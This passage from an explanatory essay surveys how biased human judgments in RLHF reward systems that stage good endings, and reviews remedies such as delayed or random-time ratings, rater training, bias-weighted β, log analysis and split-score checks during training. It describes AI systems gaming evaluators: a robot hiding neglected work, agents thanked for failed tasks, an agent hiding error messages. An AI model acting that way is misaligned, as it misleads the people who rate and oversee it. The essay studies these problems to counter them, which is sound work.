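Developers can sometimes train models on real consequences without waiting for them. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to predict events that have already happened, while hiding information from after the prediction date. This works for forecasts because the model's answer doesn't change the event. It is harder to use for advice, because no record shows how much a customer would have liked a dishwasher they didn't buy.

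Even real consequences don't help if the person judging never sees them. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, fine-tuned small language models every night on the attempts a judge had accepted that day. One judge was a separate model that read only the simulated user's request and reaction. In a customer-service test where customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed the task, 80% of the attempts this judge accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In a shopping test where users knew the outcome, the best version of the judge kept four of five models, for two weeks, close to the level reached by training on true outcomes, but they declined later.

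### When waiting only moves the ending

Judging later removes the incentive to stage a good ending if evaluators discover the neglected work before they give their ratings. A robot that hides crumbs under the tablecloth gains nothing if the household lifts the cloth at breakfast and rates the robot afterwards. The chipped plates might go unnoticed for months, and by then nobody would know which run had damaged them. Training on ratings given at breakfast would therefore discourage the robot from hiding crumbs but not from chipping plates.

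Waiting longer to collect judgments has drawbacks. Developers get them later, and the policy may have changed a lot by then. Chance events also have more time to affect the judgment. For example, if a guest breaks a glass before breakfast, the household might blame the robot.

Whether the system keeps working until the evaluator judges it matters even more. The shopping chatbot had finished its job before the customer learned the outcome, but a household robot works every day. If the household rates it once a month, it can be careless for most of the month and do excellent work on the last day. With a = b = 0.4, the last step counts 41 times as much as a middle one in a ten-step run and 121 times as much in a 30-step run. When an evaluator weights endings like this, a longer wait lets the system gain more by staging a good ending.

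The household could instead rate the robot on a day it can't predict, with every day of the month equally likely. The extra weight on the ending would then be spread evenly across the month on average, so the robot would have no reason to save its effort for a particular day. Peaks would still be a problem, because a striking piece of work on the first day would count whenever the rating came.

Judging at random times is less useful for a single conversation or repair, because it has an obvious end. The evaluator should instead wait until the consequences they care about have had time to appear and the system can no longer affect how those consequences look.

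## Changing what evaluators see and how their judgments are used

Hindsight feedback changes when people judge. Developers can also change what evaluators see, how they use it to choose, and how much the reward model learns from their choices. Once a policy is running, developers can check its records for problems that don't show up in its scores.

### Showing more than the ending

The easiest change is to the video player. When Bewley and Lecue collected comparisons, they showed two short videos side by side on a loop, with no time limit. Showing both at once should keep the order of the clips from affecting the choice, and looping lets people review the middle as often as they like. The researchers hoped only to "partially mitigate the peak-end effect", and they didn't compare looped clips with clips played once.

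Looping should help a rater who has forgotten the middle of a run, but it may do little for one who remembers the middle and gives it no weight, as the cold-water students did with the length of the trials. It is also impractical for an hour-long run.

For long runs, the software can show short clips instead. Cutting clips at random averages out much of an end bias, as calculated earlier, but it leaves the last few steps of the run with too much weight and little data. To avoid this, the software could pick single moments uniformly at random, show a few seconds on either side for context, and ask people to rate only the marked moment. This works badly when the quality of a moment depends on something much earlier. For example, a rater who sees four seconds of washing can't tell that the robot is washing the same plate for the third time.

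A person could also rate every moment while the software adds up the ratings, so that memory can't reweight them. At one rating every five seconds, a ten-minute run needs 120 ratings instead of one. *PREFAB* (2026), a method for people who label their own emotions, reduces this work by asking for labels only at key moments, partly because earlier evidence showed that peaks and endings strongly influence retrospective labels. That may be sensible for modelling feelings, but for rating a robot it would leave out the middle of the run, where the robot may be careless. Rating the same number of randomly chosen moments would take no more work and would cover the middle.

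Some moment-by-moment information needs no extra work from people. In Wang's study of robot corrections, the software compared a person's corrected path with the robot's planned path. One version compared the average value of the two paths. Another matched them at 30 points and assumed that the person's path was better at every one. With a neural network as the value function, the mismatch with the true goal was 0.703 using averages and 0.073 using matched points. With a simple linear function it fell only from 1.704 to 1.574, and matching points did not improve predictions of when people would intervene. The assumption that the person's path is better at every point can also be wrong, for example if the person takes a detour that looks worse at first.

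### Teaching evaluators to judge differently

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit a formula, rather than look for a formula that describes those choices, as researchers usually do. They taught participants the rewards in a delivery game played on a grid, then tried to get them to compare clips by total reward or by regret. They wanted to change how people used the rewards to choose, without changing what people valued.

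The researchers tried three methods. The first displayed each clip's total reward or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. This isn't possible in ordinary RLHF, where nobody knows the true reward, but it shows how far people can be influenced. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and let them practise with feedback. The third changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage people to judge by total reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage them to judge by regret.

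The researchers then fitted a reward function to each group's choices and calculated the best policy under it. The last column of the table shows whether that policy came close to the true optimum more often than one learned from an untreated control group.

| Method | Target | People (treated / control) | Choices closer to target? | Better policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Total | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
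| Display the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Total | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch games | Total | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Change the question | Total | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

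As the third row shows, people learned to follow the totals closely, but the resulting policies got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that totals don't identify the reward function, a problem Knox and colleagues illustrated with the agent that could gain or lose a point at every step. Raters who add up steps would stop overvaluing the robot's tidy ending, but they would also stop marking it down for leaving a tray over the edge of the counter. For clips from the middle of a task, regret seems the better target.

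Regret is harder to teach, though. People who had learned to calculate it and then learned a new spaceship game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to calculate totals, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Untrained people also followed regret fairly closely already, so training had less room to improve their judgments. The researchers suggest teaching people to estimate regret by intuition instead.

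Small changes in wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the vehicle ended up, even when that depended on luck. The question instead significantly shifted choices towards regret, which ignores luck.

They propose using such differences by collecting one set of judgments from people who judge results and another from people who judge decisions. The first group can say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, even if the second says that buying the ticket was a mistake. Judging the result and the decision separately might help an evaluator prone to outcome bias distinguish between them.

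These experiments didn't measure whether training reduced the weight evaluators gave to peaks or endings. Because the researchers released their data and the true reward of every step is known, anyone could estimate those weights from the choices of the trained and untrained groups and compare them. The groups are small, so only a large difference would be detectable.

### Trusting some judgments less

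If evaluators can't be trained out of a bias, the reward model can learn less from the choices it probably affected. Developers usually give β in the comparison formula one value for everybody. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own value:

β = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ (theta) sets how high D must be to reduce β substantially, and k sets how sharply β falls. When β is near zero, the choice is treated as almost random, so the reward model learns little from it. D depends on the response the person chose, not just on the question, so a sound choice in a situation that invites bias keeps its influence.

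Suppose four people compare the same two responses, and three choose the biased one. With the adjustment, the fitted reward will favour the correct response only if the β of the single correct choice is more than three times the β of each biased choice. Let D be 0.8 for the biased choices and 0.2 for the correct one, with θ at 0.5. If k is 10, β is about 0.05 for the biased choices and 0.95 for the correct one, which easily meets the condition. If k is 2, the values are about 0.35 and 0.65, and the fitted reward still favours the biased response.

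The main experiment used about 29,000 test cases designed to expose 29 cognitive biases in language models. Each offered a correct answer and a typical biased one. The researchers used no human participants and simulated biased evaluators by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of comparisons. They then trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train a seven-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often the trained model gave correct answers.

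| Biased choices per correct choice | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before training, the model was right 42.4% of the time. When biased choices outnumbered correct ones three to one, other fixed values of β and random values did about as badly as a β of 1. The adjustment did not significantly reduce performance on a separate test of truthfulness.

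These are large gains, but much of the information may have come from the judge. When only two answers are available, a judge that can spot the biased one can usually identify the correct one. Compared with fixed β, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. Training directly on the judge's choices would show how much the simulated human judgments added. The method also needs some known answers, because the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where they were consistently wrong.

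Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. The adjustments still did more good on the pairs the judge got right than harm on the pairs it got wrong, but the ratio of benefit to harm fell from 1.84 to 1.12. The test recalculated β without retraining a policy. A ratio just above one also doesn't guarantee that correct choices will outweigh three times as many biased ones.

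This method could be used against staging only if the judge could detect when a person had preferred a run for its ending even though the work was worse. The judge would need to see the whole run and avoid being swayed by the ending too. A judge that rejected every preference for a run with a good ending would discard many good judgments.

### Estimating the weights and removing them

A developer could instead model the bias directly by replacing the plain sum in the comparison formula with H, the score that weights the peak, the end and the mean separately. They would fit the weights a and b together with a network that estimates the quality of each step, then discard the weights and train the policy on the sum of the estimated qualities. Kim and colleagues' reward model similarly uses its fitted weights only to explain the comparisons, but they did not design it to remove a bias.

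The main difficulty is deciding what to remove. Suppose one household values every step equally but judges ten-step runs with b = 0.4 and a = 0, so the last step counts 7.7 times as much as any other. A second household has guests who arrive just as the robot finishes, and it actually values the last step 7.7 times as much. Both households make the same choices between whole runs. Removing the extra weight would correct the first household's judgments but override the second's.

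The opposite mistake is just as damaging. If evaluators weight every step equally and the developer wrongly assumes that b is 0.4, a reward model that can recognize the last step will undervalue it by a factor of 7.7 relative to the others, and the policy will learn to neglect endings.

To tell the households apart, the developer could show the same step at different positions in a clip. If a household gives the step extra weight only when the clip ends there, its position is probably the cause. If the household gives it extra weight whenever the guests are at the door, the weight probably reflects what the household values. When results are predictable, concern for what happens next doesn't undermine this test, because the regret of a step is the same wherever it falls in a clip. When results are unpredictable, a viewer whose clip stops at the overhanging tray has to guess what followed,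 while one who sees more knows whether the tray fell. Telling both viewers what happened next would remove that difference.

Peaks are harder to fit because the developer doesn't know which moment the person found most striking. Wang's peak-and-drop model had to alternate between estimating where each peak fell and refitting the values, and it fit worse than a model of steady decline. Since a psychologically plausible correction can fit worse than a simpler one, developers should check that it predicts new choices better before using it to remove a bias.

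### Reading the record

A software agent's full record, or log, contains its instructions, each action and its result, and usually the final grade. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that final results can't support the conclusions people draw from them. An agent may pass a test by finding the answer online, or fail because a tool is broken. A coding agent gets the same failing result whether it makes a small syntax error or deletes a whole branch of a project.

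Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent deals with a simulated customer under an airline's rules. They examined logs from 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine were inconsistent with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. On average, the models solved 20.8% of the tasks on all five attempts, and this rose to 40.0% when the researchers excluded the faulty tasks.

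These figures imply a success rate of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The researchers had looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, so excluding the faulty ones was likely to raise the average, but they also checked each suspected fault by hand. If developers used the same grades as a training reward, the agent would often get no reward for correct work.

The logs also revealed differences between models with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their scores suggested they were about equally capable.

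The UK's AI Security Institute also warns that pass rates alone can hide important detail. It analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its own tests, and each transcript was equivalent to dozens of pages. Language models have to do much of the reading at that scale. Kirgis and colleagues recommend giving the models a written rubric and comparing their labels with human labels on logs that weren't used to write the rubric. The first step in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) is to decide what the analysis is for. The paper uses logs to check whether a test of 40 cybersecurity challenges worked as intended.

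To look for staging, researchers could add a rubric item on whether the work before the final step was worse than the final step suggests. They should then count how many of these cases evaluators scored highly and how many they marked down. If nearly all were marked down, staging isn't raising the scores much.

Critics object that using language models to read long logs is expensive and creates a second evaluation problem. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a specified behaviour is easier than completing the task, and that researchers learn more from reading a few logs closely than from running more tests. Neither reply covers the case where the readings become part of the reward. An agent would then gain by making its log look good, as the agent in Lang and colleagues' example did by hiding its error messages.

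### What optimization does to a partial remedy

A remedy that improves judgments may still fail once a policy trains against them. In the earlier amplification example, halving the reward gap between staged and steady runs cut the share of staged runs at κ = 1 from 41% to 16%. But the share depends on κ multiplied by the gap, so doubling the amount of optimization to κ = 2 would bring it back to 41%.

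Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest to testing their remedy under the strongest possible optimization, because they calculated the best policy under each learned reward. But the games were tiny and the evaluators could see everything that mattered, so there was little to exploit. Horter and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy against a fixed reward model. The questions had a few set answers, and the main experiments varied how common biased choices were, not how strongly training optimized for the reward.

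Liang and colleagues' hindsight feedback has also been used to train chatbots, which people then tested, but the minimal reward correction has not been used in policy training. Wang's matched comparisons improved estimates of the goal, but no robot was trained on them, and Kirgis and colleagues used logs only for evaluation. No one has directly tested whether looping clips or removing fitted peak and end weights makes judgments of behaviour more accurate.

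### Checking for staging during training

Because few remedies have been tested against strong optimization, developers need a way to notice staging as it develops. They could have one group of people score whole runs and another score pieces drawn at random from the same runs. A policy that moves its effort into the ending will raise the first score and lower the second, so the gap between them should widen.

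The following hypothetical numbers add scores for random pieces to the earlier ten-step example of steady and staged runs, with a = b = 0.4. Each piece is a single step, which people score accurately on the same scale.

| Stage of training | Staged runs | Whole-run score | Random-piece score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 6.13 | 5.84 | 0.29 |
| κ = 1 | 41% | 7.04 | 4.70 | 2.34 |
| κ = 2 | 90% | 8.30 | 3.13 | 5.17 |

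Someone who saw only the whole-run scores would think that training was going well. Scores for longer pieces would reveal the problem almost as clearly. If people scored five-step pieces with the same bias, a staged run's average would rise only from 2.8 to 3.12, because just one of the six possible pieces includes the ending.

The check needn't require many scores. Suppose differences between raters give individual scores a standard deviation of 2. With 100 whole-run scores and 100 piece scores at each stage, the widening between the start and κ = 1 would be about four times its standard error. A rise in staging from 5% to 16% would be harder to detect, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 400 scores of each kind at each stage.

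The gap at the start means little because the groups may use the scale differently. The developer should save copies of the policy throughout training, then have raters score a mix of runs from all the copies in one period, without knowing which copy produced which run. Otherwise, a gradual change in the raters' standards could look like a change in the policy.

The gap can also widen because the robot has improved. If it learns to sort the plates by size so that they fit in the cupboard, the benefit may be obvious over a whole run but invisible in a random piece. To distinguish this from staging, a third group could watch whole runs and rate each step as it happens. If their average rises with the whole-run score, the improvement is probably real, but if it falls with the piece score, staging is more likely.

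A steady gap doesn't rule out other problems. A robot could raise both scores by repeating a flourish throughout the run, and neither group would notice chips on the undersides of the plates. The developer should also keep some of the piece scores out of training. A policy trained on all of them could learn to do whatever impresses people in a short clip, and the gap might then stay small while the work got worse.
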